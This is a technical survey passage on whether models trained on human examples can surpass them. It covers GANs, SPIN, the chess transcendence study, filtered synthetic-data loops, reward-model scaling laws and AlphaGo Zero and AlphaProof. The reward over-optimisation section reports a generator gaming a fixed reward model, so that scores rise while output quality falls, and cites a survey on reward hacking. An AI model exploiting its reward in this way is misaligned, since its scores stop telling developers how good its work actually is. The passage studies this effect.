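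Later methods did better. *Deceive D* (2021) reports an FID of 37.83 for StyleGAN2 trained on 5,000 faces without augmentation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data-Efficient GANs in Image Generation* (2022) lists 8.38 for ADA combined with the method from *Deceive D*, though the figure rises to 18.89 with only 1,000 faces. In *Ensembling Off the Shelf Models for GAN Training* (2022), a generator trained on 10,000 cat pictures matched the FID of a StyleGAN2 trained on 1.6 million. Its classifier used networks already trained on other images, which reduces the number of cat pictures needed but brings in outside information.

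GANs are now mostly of historical interest, because diffusion models have replaced them in most image generation, but some research continues. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) describes a simpler version with a proof that training converges once it is close to a solution. More stable training makes it easier for the generator to match the distribution of human examples, but it is still trained to match that same distribution.

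### Self-play fine-tuning

A similar loop for language models makes its ceiling unusually easy to see. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their method SPIN. It starts from a model that has already been through fine-tuning on a set of prompts with reference answers. In each round, the current model $p_t$ writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$. A new model $p_\theta$ then trains to favour the reference answer $y$ over $y'$ by minimising

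$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)} - \lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right], \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

The quantity $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$ serves as the classifier, so there is no separate classifier model. Here $p_\theta$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the new and previous models give an answer, and a high value means that the answer looks like a reference answer. The new model is both the classifier for this round and the generator for the next, when its own answers become the ones to avoid. A larger $\lambda$ makes the model change less in each round.

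The loss is lowest when $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$ equals $\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_t)$, apart from a constant for each prompt. This is the GAN's best classifier again, written as log-odds instead of a probability. Rearranging it gives the next generator:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Answers that are less common in the model's output than in the references become more likely, and those that are more common become less likely. Suppose a prompt has one correct answer and one wrong one, and 60% of the references are correct. With $\lambda = 2$, two generators would change as follows.

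| Correct answers after | Generator worse than its references | Generator better than its references |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 90% |
| Round 1 | 38.0% | 78.6% |
| Round 2 | 48.9% | 70.1% |
| Round 3 | 54.5% | 65.2% |
| Round 4 | 57.3% | 62.7% |
| Limit | 60% | 60% |

The better generator loses its advantage because its extra correct answers make it easy to distinguish from the references. In the first section's example, a fairly accurate classifier of correctness took a generator from 20% to nearly 100%. SPIN can't do this with these references, however accurate its classifier becomes. (The formula also needs $\lambda$ to be above 1/2. Below that, each exact update overshoots the target by more than the last.)

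Chen and colleagues prove that the loop stops once $p_t$ matches the reference distribution. At that point, $y$ and $y'$ come from the same distribution, so the difference inside $\ell$ averages zero for any new model. Since $\ell$ is convex, the average loss can't be below $\ell(0)$, which the unchanged model already achieves. They also prove that if the distributions differ, the loss can still be lowered for some value of $\lambda$.

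They started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B that the company Hugging Face had fine-tuned on 200,000 dialogues, and used 50,000 prompts from those dialogues. The average score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics rose from 58.14 to 60.80 in the first round and 62.12 in the second. Two more rounds added only about one point in total, raising it to 63.16.

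In one example, the starting model answered a question about commuting in Southampton with percentages that were probably made up. The reference answer included a disclaimer about having no current data and named buses as the usual choice. After a round of SPIN, the model's answer included a similar disclaimer and a general description.

SPIN made these gains without new examples, by getting more out of dialogues the model had already seen. Two more passes of ordinary fine-tuning over the full set gained less than one point. After two rounds, SPIN had also outperformed a model trained on about 62,000 additional comparisons judged by GPT-4. Chen and colleagues call their references human-annotated, but the dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the target was another language model's writing, which may be better or worse than a person's.

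The slowdown matches the theorem's prediction, but training might have stalled for other reasons, and four rounds with a single model can't show how close it got to the reference distribution. Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed target "inherently imposes a ceiling" and suggest getting past it with a target that changes during training.

### Imitators that beat their sources

GANs and SPIN both aim at exact imitation, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that an exact imitator can't outperform the best of the experts it learned from. In their setting, each of $k$ experts is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any question. The imitator's probabilities are the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward:

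$$R(\text{imitator}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\text{expert}_i) \le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

This applies to an imitator that samples answers at the rates it learned. Developers can also sample at a lower temperature, which shifts probability towards the likeliest outputs. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, which is like choosing the experts' most common answer. Suppose chess players find the best move in a position 40% of the time and otherwise make one of six different blunders, each 10% of the time. A model that imitates them exactly also finds the best move 40% of the time, but near zero temperature it finds that move almost every time.

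Low temperature can also combine the knowledge of specialists. If two experts are each always right in their own half of a subject and guess among ten options in the other half, each scores 55%, and so does a model that imitates the pair exactly. But the correct answer is the model's most likely answer to every question, so the model scores 100% at low temperature. Like the annotators' majority vote, low temperature doesn't help when most of the experts share a mistake.

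Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained small language models to predict the next character in records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them the board. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They estimated the models' ratings from 300 games each against Stockfish, a chess program, at three strengths.

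At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500. The 1000 model was about 500 points above the best player in its data, far more than the uncertainty in the ratings could explain. At ordinary temperature, neither model showed this advantage. The 1500 model didn't outperform the best player in its data at any temperature.

Lowering the temperature of the 1000 model increased its estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players make different blunders at critical moments and the model averages them away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. In the positions common enough to compare,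 the stronger groups' moves were indeed less varied. With only three groups, the explanation is plausible but not established.

The experiment shows that a model can outplay everyone it imitates. It doesn't show that such a model can surpass the best humans, and the model's rating of around 1500 is roughly that of the weakest Stockfish setting Zhang and colleagues used. They say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert couldn't.

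The chess experiment also isn't a loop. If developers trained a second model on the first one's low-temperature games, those games would contain almost the same move every time a given position came up. There would be hardly any random error left to remove, so most of the gain would come in the first round. Losing variety, as the image generators did, does less harm in chess because a single good move in each position is enough.

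### Other ways past the human examples

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, identifies five ways an imitator can do better than people. Zhang and colleagues analyse two of them, removing noise and combining specialists. Combining specialists helps when the people who write about a subject know it. They don't always, and Cunningham points out that a model will answer questions about astrology like an astrologer.

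The other three could take a model beyond what any of its sources knows:

- Interpolation combines different people's knowledge to answer a question that none of them could. A model might translate between two languages that no single person speaks.
- Different prior assumptions may let a model find a pattern that people missed in their own observations, such as a cycle in astronomical records.
- Tacit knowledge is what people use when they judge something but can't put into words or act on directly. A model that learns their judgements can search for whatever they would rate highest.

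Whether these count as superhuman depends on the comparison. Cunningham's weakest standard is that the model's error be smaller than the average person's. Stricter standards compare the model with the average of everyone's answers, or with the best individual. The strictest compares it on each question with whoever answers that question best. He argues that noise removal and specialisation can easily meet all but the strictest standard, which would need one of the other three mechanisms. The chess models beat the best individual in their data, at least among the players they imitated.

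He found little clear evidence of models meeting the strictest standard through imitation, partly because many tests treat human answers as correct and so can't detect better ones. His main example of tacit knowledge is a system whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time. That system learned from human ratings of summaries, so its classifier scored how good a summary was rather than whether a human wrote it. The human writers also may not have been aiming for what the raters wanted.

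Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that predicting human text can take more ability than any of its authors had. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as 8051, 83, 97. A person can write a line by picking two primes and multiplying them. But to predict what follows 8051, a model has to factor it, and with large enough primes no known method can do that in a reasonable time. Similarly, a scientist reports the result of an experiment after seeing it, while a model predicting the paper has to work out the result in advance.

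Yudkowsky contrasts GANs with language models. A GAN's generator can choose its own primes and multiply them, so it can satisfy the classifier without factoring anything, even if the classifier checks the multiplication. A language model in pre-training has to assign probabilities to the particular text that someone wrote, and it loses score for every part it fails to anticipate.

The argument refutes the idea that the prediction task stops rewarding ability at the human level, but it doesn't show that training will produce ability beyond that level. A model can continue to predict the factors poorly and improve its predictions of easier text instead. Yudkowsky doesn't expect models to factor large numbers.

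The model also might not show this ability in what it writes. A model that could predict Venus's position better than astronomers might still repeat their errors when asked a question the way an astronomer would be, because its sources would have answered with those errors. Cunningham suggests prompting it with the start of an observation record instead, so that the most likely continuation is where Venus actually was.

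## A fixed, imperfect classifier used as a filter

A GAN's classifier keeps training on the generator's latest outputs. Developers can instead keep a classifier fixed and use it as a filter in each round. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, by Bingji Yi and colleagues, analyzes what happens over repeated rounds when that classifier is mostly right but slightly off.

### A filter with its own estimate

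Yi and colleagues use linear regression, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues did for unfiltered loops. The true rule is $y = x^{\top}\theta^{\star} + \xi$, where $\theta^{\star}$ is the list of true coefficients and $\xi$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Yi and colleagues add a classifier that discards some of the noisy labels each fitted rule produces, and they fit the next rule to the labels that remain.

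The classifier has its own estimate of the coefficients, $\theta_c$. It accepts a labelled input if

$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\lVert x\rVert + \sigma_c$$

which means that the label is close enough to the one $\theta_c$ predicts. A smaller $r$ makes the filter stricter, and $\sigma_c$ is an allowance for noise. The distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^{\star}$ is the classifier's bias. The generator never receives $\theta_c$ itself, only the effect of many yes-or-no decisions.

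The proofs split the regression into separate problems with one unknown number each, and one of these is enough to show what happens. Suppose the true average is 0 and a single measurement is typically off by 1. People take 100 measurements, so their average is typically off by 0.1. The generator draws new numbers from a bell curve around that average, and the classifier accepts those within 1 of its own estimate. The accepted numbers then determine the next generator's average.

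If the generator's average is above the classifier's estimate, the filter cuts more from the top of the curve than from the bottom, which pulls the average down. Each round removes about 71% of the distance between the average and the estimate. Once the average reaches the estimate, the filter cuts equally from both sides and the average stops moving, regardless of the true value.

A looser filter, which accepts anything within 2 of its estimate, closes only about 23% of the gap per round. It needs 18 rounds to close 99% of the gap, while the stricter filter needs 4. But both filters have the same centre, so the generator ends up in the same place with either one.

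For the full regression, let $e_k$ be the expected squared distance between the generator's coefficients and the classifier's after $k$ rounds. Yi and colleagues' proof comes down to a bound on each round:

$$e_{k+1} \le \rho^2 e_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

Here $p$ is the number of coefficients, $n_k$ is the number of accepted labels per coefficient in that round, and $\rho$ is a constant below 1 that depends on how strict the filter is (0.29 and 0.77 in the example). The first term is what remains of the previous distance, which only the filter shrinks, and the second is the round's sampling noise. If $n_k$ grows without limit, $e_k$ goes to zero and the generator converges to $\theta_c$.

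The condition that $n_k$ grows matters. In *Spend Wisely*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) studied a similar loop and proved that if developers keep the same number of outputs every round, there is at least a one in four chance that the generator stays short of the best possible score by a fixed margin. If the number grows, the generator can get as close to that score as they like. The most efficient schedule in the worst case is exponential growth, because later rounds mostly erase the errors of earlier ones. Because the outputs are generated, keeping more of them requires more computing but no more human work.

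### Less variance, more bias

A filtered loop can beat the human data it started from because that data is noisy. In the one-number example, the average of 100 measurements has no systematic error, but chance puts it about 0.1 away from the truth. Filtering shrinks that chance error and adds a systematic one, the pull towards the classifier's estimate. With $n_0$ human measurements and $n_1$ accepted outputs, the squared error after one round is approximately

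$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{m_2}{n_1} + m_1^2 + \frac{m_2^2+m_1m_3}{n_0}\right)$$

compared with $\sigma^2/n_0$ at the start. The quantities $m_1$, $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the mean, variance and third central moment of the noise that would get through the filter if the generator were exactly right. The first term is the noise in the generated data, the second is the added bias, and the third is mainly what remains of the original chance error. A filter centred on the truth has $m_1 = 0$. Since $m_2$ is always below 1, that filter improves the estimate whenever $n_1$ is large enough.

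The table continues the example with the stricter filter and unlimited generated numbers. It gives the squared error as a multiple of the human average's squared error.

| Classifier's estimate is off by | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round 1 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 4.6 |
| Round 2 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 1.21 | 7.5 |
| Round 3 | below 0.01 | 0.24 | 1.37 | 8.6 |
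| Limit | 0 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 9.0 |

In the long run, the loop beats the human average only if the classifier's estimate is closer to the truth than that average. In the column for 0.12, the first round cuts the error by a fifth, so a developer who tested the model at that point would probably continue, but every later round leaves the model worse than it was at the start. Even a perfect classifier needs several rounds, because each round of filtering removes only part of the error.

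Yi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight coefficients. Over 60 rounds with a biased classifier, the rule settled on the classifier's coefficients instead of the true ones. Changing the shape of the acceptance region did not affect this result.

They also prove that a filter has to reject numbers that are too low as well as numbers that are too high. If it rejects only numbers above some limit, the generator's average eventually falls below any given value. This may be related to Egashira and colleagues' finding that training went worse when the check accepted near misses on only one side.

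The theory assumes that a single correct set of coefficients exists and that the generator can represent it. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that something like language may have no single true model, so they also tested the loop on images and text.

### Digits and news summaries

The image experiment used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and a variational autoencoder, a fairly simple image generator. The first generator trained on only 500 of the real images. A classifier that had learned to tell real digits from generated ones then scored each new batch, and the next generator trained on the top 10% for each digit. After 40 rounds, the best generator had an FID of 21.17 (lower is better), compared with 17.56 for one trained directly on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the images degraded badly.

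A generator that had seen less than 1% of the real images came close to matching one that had seen them all. But the classifier that filtered its output had trained on all 60,000. The classifier's choices passed on information from the 59,500 images the generator hadn't seen, so the loop didn't need new human data.

Two variations support this reading. When the classifiers were trained on fewer real images, the gains were smaller, and the weaker classifiers led to an early plateau or even a decline. When the generator started from all 60,000 images, so that the classifier had no extra information to add, filtering prevented the collapse that unfiltered retraining caused but no longer improved FID.

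Even the successful runs eventually got worse on a likelihood score, which penalises a generator for giving real digits a low probability (again, lower is better). In Yi and colleagues' 50-round runs, this score improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, ending at about 111, compared with 92.12 for the generator trained on all the real images. The final score was about the same whether they added 5,000, 30,000 or 50,000 more generated images each round. The digits kept getting sharper even as the score worsened. A likely reason is that the classifier rejected too many of the digits that were hard to draw, so the generator produced clean digits but covered less of the range of real handwriting.

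The text experiment used a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned on an eighth of a set of news articles with human-written summaries. In each round the model summarised the training articles, and the filter kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Over 15 rounds the model's score on test articles rose and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop did not improve. This filter is an oracle, meaning a classifier that is right by construction, only because it has the human-written summaries. The loop therefore again used human work that the generator hadn't trained on directly.

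### A threshold between failure and success

In Yi and colleagues' regression, a slightly better classifier gives a slightly better result. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found a sudden switch instead, in a setting where labels are either right or wrong and there is only one round. The generator gets a share $p$ of its labels wrong. The filter keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$, and a new model trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the new model is always right if

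$$p < p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and always wrong if $p$ is above $p_\star$. The condition is the same as $(1-p)\phi > p\psi$, which means that most of the surviving labels are correct. A filter that accepts 90% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones has a threshold of 0.9, so it can rescue a generator that is wrong almost nine times out of ten.

In the first section's worked example, each generator copied the error rate of its training set, and that filter would therefore have needed several rounds. Feng and colleagues' new model doesn't copy the errors, because the correct labels outnumber them. Yi and colleagues object that this treats the generator's mistakes as random label noise and ignores their structure. The switch is also more gradual with limited examples. In one simulation with a weak filter, about 10,000 examples worked better than a larger number.

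In the first real test, Feng and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its usual answer was within 1% of the right one in 20.2% of cases. At least one of its 50 leading candidate answers was that close in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability was no better than its usual answer, so the model's own probabilities couldn't be used to pick out the good answers.

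A new model trained on 10 million unfiltered answers performed worse than the original generator, while an exact filter nearly doubled the accuracy. The researchers then let some wrong answers through at random. Filtering still helped with $p_\star$ at around 0.65, which corresponds to accepting just over half of the wrong answers. They describe this as close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that rate was about 80%. The formula seems more useful for ranking filters than for predicting the threshold.

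Their second test used news summaries written by Llama-2, which was again first trained on an eighth of the human-written summaries. They compared three filters: word overlap with the human summaries, a fine-tuned Llama-3 model's judgement, and Llama-2's own judgement. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but the summaries it selected were hardly better for training than random ones, and Llama-2's selections worked better than Llama-3's. So a classifier that is better at the task isn't necessarily better at spotting a particular generator's mistakes.

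The filter that used the human summaries did best. A model trained on the top eighth of the generated summaries outscored one trained on all the human-written ones. So using human data to filter generated examples can work better than training a model to imitate it. However, the filter and the final test both measured word overlap, which somewhat favours the filter in this comparison.

### Rising reward, falling variety

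The regression theory can't show a loss of variety, because every round adds noise of the same size. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) lets the generator take any distribution. Its model is based on image services such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge their favourite, and a public dataset consists of these enlarged pictures.

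In the model, a user sees $K$ outputs and picks output $x$ with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is the reward. The next generator learns the distribution of the picks. When $K$ is very large, this gives

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]} \qquad\text{and so}\qquad p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

If one output's reward is one unit higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 per round, or about 22,000 over ten rounds. Ferbach and colleagues point out that RLHF aims at the same distribution. In RLHF, developers subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. Picking for $t$ rounds corresponds to a penalty of strength $1/t$, so more rounds correspond to a weaker penalty.

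For any $K$, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r}] \ge \mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r^{*}}}$$

where $r^{*}$ is the highest reward the starting generator can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to how much the outputs differ in reward, and the loop uses up those differences as it goes. As in the worked example, only the top-scoring outputs remain in the limit, and the loop can't get past $r^{*}$.

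This theorem is about reward, which it treats as correct by definition. Whether quality also rises depends on what the reward measures. In an experiment with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, each round produced 50,000 images and kept 2,500, favouring those that an image classifier was most confident about. The reward wasn't tied to any category, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of categories grew more uneven over 20 rounds. When the experimenters mixed real pictures into the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced, and average confidence still rose but levelled off.

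### A weak source of correct answers

A filter can't select an answer that the generator never gives. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, asked how much outside help is enough to fix this, and their answer is very little. They assume an exact check of the model's answers, so their filter has no errors to amplify. They add a labeller, who might be a person, and who needs to be right only a share $\beta$ of the time. Each round has four steps:

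1. The model answers every training problem $k$ times, and the check picks out correct answers.
2. Problems with no correct answer go to the labeller, who gives one new answer to each.
3. The new answers go into the training data unchecked, with a small total weight $\alpha$.
4. The model trains on everything collected so far.

Once the labeller happens to get a problem right, the model starts giving that answer some of the time. With enough attempts, it will give it again, and this time the check recognises it. Correct answers therefore build up while the weight of the unchecked ones stays fixed. To get all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the model's answers right, with high probability, the number of rounds has to be at least

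$$T = \frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta} + \frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon} + 1$$

With a labeller who is right 10% of the time, a target of 99% and $\alpha = \varepsilon$, the procedure takes 74 rounds. It resembles boosting, which combines many barely useful classifiers into an accurate one by focusing each new classifier on the examples the earlier ones got wrong. Unlike boosting, it uses a strong learner with weak data.

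The main difficulty is the assumption that the labeller is right at least a fraction $\beta$ of the time on whatever problems are left. Those will be the hard ones, and someone who can solve the easiest tenth of a problem set may solve none of the rest. Amin and colleagues reply that an improving model gives people nearly correct drafts to work from. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. The labeller in them was the original model with a fixed number of attempts, and they used the known solutions to sort its answers. The theorem also covers only the training problems.

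The table shows the percentage of test problems that Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, solved after different kinds of training.

| Training | School mathematics | Python programming |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pre-training | 21.9 | 27.4 |
| Human-written solutions | 36.9 | 25.8 |
| Five rounds, no filter | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| Five rounds, exact filter only | 37.1 | 32.0 |
| Five rounds, filter and weak labels for failed problems | 44.6 | 32.8 |
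| Five rounds, filter and weak labels for random problems | 42.0 | 33.4 |

On mathematics, training with the exact filter alone worked as well as training on human-written solutions, and adding the weak labels raised the score by several points. On programming, with only 374 training problems, the filtered versions did about equally well.

### Pushing too hard against a fixed reward model

Most chatbot developers have no exact way to check outputs, so they rely on a reward model trained on human comparisons. If they push the generator too far towards high scores, the scores keep rising while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation.

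Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure overoptimisation carefully, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's comparisons. They then optimised a generator against the proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its outputs.

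They measured how far the generator had moved by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original one. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new generator makes its own outputs than the old one did. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

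The first formula is for taking the highest-scoring of $n$ samples (best-of-$n$), and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constant $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly over-optimisation counteracts that rise. Both constants differ between the methods. With best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

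The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so developers could predict the peak for one reward model from others. A common precaution is to penalise the generator for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score.

Later work found the same rise and fall with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, although a simple quadratic fitted about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes over-optimisation as persisting across RLHF, these direct methods and selection among finished outputs.

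These formulas leave open how the peak depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, suggest an answer. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$. Developers have $M$ comparisons and may move the generator by a KL divergence of at most $K$. Whatever method they use, the average gain in quality is at most

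$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2\pi_A M)\}}$$

where $\pi_A$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $M$ comes from a simple count. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and contain no information about any others, so the developers can do no better than to pick the best relevant response among those $2M$. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve grows only like $\sqrt{2\log N}$.

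Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. Growth with the square root of $\min\{\log M, K\}$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The fit is better than one might expect, because the theory assumes that reward models don't generalise from responses they have seen to similar ones, and real reward models do. The gold model is itself a network, so the experiment measures how well one network learns another's preferences rather than human preferences.

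If the law holds for human raters, more comparisons increase the gain achievable with a fixed reward model, but very slowly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would add about 9%. Developers should also set $K$, the limit on KL divergence, in line with $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising it by only about 2.3, however much computing power is available for optimisation.

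## Exact rules as the classifier: Go and formal proof

A reward model stops helping once the generator finds outputs that the model overrates. Board games avoid this problem because their rules determine who won, and Pope and Mowshowitz both treated them as exceptions. Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory, is the usual counterexample to a human ceiling. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built one Go program that began from human games and another that used none.

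### From human games to none

According to DeepMind (2017), the earlier versions of its program AlphaGo first trained on thousands of games by amateurs and professionals. One network learned to predict the experts' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. Another learned to predict the winner of games the program played against itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. This program had already surpassed the human examples it started from.

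In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described AlphaGo Zero, which started from random parameters and never saw a human game. Its single network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a value $v$, which estimates who will win. Before each move, a tree search uses this network to look ahead. It runs 1,600 simulations, each of which follows one line of play a little further than before. At every position $s$ along the way, the search picks the move $a$ with the highest

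$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through the move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $k$ is a constant. The second term makes the search try moves with high $P$ first. The term shrinks for each move as the search tries it, so $Q$ gradually outweighs $P$.

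Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to a move that wins half the time and 10% to a move that wins 60% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the two moves have values of 0 and 0.2. With $k = 1$ and accurate values, the search spends about 1,420 of its 1,600 simulations on the better move, raising its probability from 10% to 89%.

The program chooses its moves according to these search shares, $\pi$, and plays the game to the end, where the rules give the result $z$. Training then changes the network to reduce

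$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

plus a penalty on large parameters, where $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result, and the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search. The next search starts from the improved network and can therefore look for better moves still.

This differs from Pope's loop in two ways. The program discards nothing, because positions from lost games are as useful for training as those from won ones. It can also try moves that the network tends not to make. The rules define every legal move, and Silver and colleagues mixed random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search might try any legal move.

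The network's value estimates are useless at first because its initial weights are random. But the rules score final positions exactly, so the network can learn to judge positions near the end of a game, then use those judgements to learn about earlier ones.

### How far AlphaGo Zero got

| | First run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
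| Opponent in the final match | the version that beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master |
| Result | 100–0 | 89–11 |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the case against human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues tested two changes to the network's design separately, each added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to win about 75% of games.

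"Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge" reports a fairer comparison, with a network of the same design trained to predict moves in human games. This network predicted human moves with 60.4% accuracy, which was the best published figure at the time and higher than AlphaGo Zero's. But AlphaGo Zero needed less than 24 hours of training to beat the player built on that network. AlphaGo Zero was rewarded only for winning under the rules of Go, whereas a GAN's classifier would have penalised it for playing unlike a human.

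AlphaGo Zero, after its longer run, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same network design and learning algorithm but started from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The result suggests that starting from human games gives no lasting advantage, but Master also used handcrafted features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, then began to play previously unknown variants more often. It learned late in training about ladders, which are long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

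Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. The final program had a rating of 5,185 with search, but its network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had a rating of 3,055, slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo. The network had evidently not learned everything the search could find. These ratings compare programs with each other, so they can't measure how far AlphaGo Zero was from perfect play.

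AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, applied the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go, using one design for all three. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 text on reinforcement learning and games, reports that it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero, even though only AlphaGo Zero exploited the symmetries of the Go board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for the chess program Stockfish. AlphaZero's advantage therefore came from choosing which positions to examine.

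### What the rules supply

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, and the rules of Go correctly determined the winner of each without any human work. They could have done so for any number of games. By contrast, Aouad and colleagues' experiments with reward models used at most 300,000 comparisons. AlphaGo Zero could also use the rules to work out the position after any move, so it could test a plan before playing it. In principle, the rules determine the best move in every position, but nobody can calculate it directly.

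Even in Go, people had to choose the classifier's scoring rules. The rules human players use aren't well defined if a game stops before the territory is settled, so Silver and colleagues trained with a formal scoring system and switched to Chinese rules for matches. The result also applies only to the whole game. A lost game can contain excellent moves, and the program needs the search and many games to identify them.

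### Formal proof

Mathematics has a similarly exact classifier if people write it in a formal language. In Lean, the language most widely used in this research, a proof is a series of instructions, called tactics, that each change what remains to be proved. A small program, the kernel, checks that the result follows from the axioms. Proofs in ordinary language have no such checker. Comparing a final answer with a known one is a weaker check, because bad reasoning can reach a right answer. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes the usual reward as pass or fail on a completed proof.

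DeepMind's AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's method to Lean. Its network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A search tries the tactics in Lean, and the network trains on the proofs the search finds.

Go games all start from an empty board, but a prover needs many different statements to prove. AlphaProof's developers collected about a million problems written in ordinary language, and a language model translated them into about 80 million Lean statements. On 50 Olympiad problems, experts judged 60% of the translations correct. The errors do little harm in training, because a mistranslated statement is still a definite mathematical claim, and AlphaProof can learn from either proving or disproving it.

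AlphaProof therefore needed a good deal of human material:

- about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text for pre-training
- about 300,000 examples of a tactic applied to a proof state, taken from human-written proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library
- the million original problems, along with plausible answers for those that asked for one
- about 3,500 problems that people had translated into Lean by hand.

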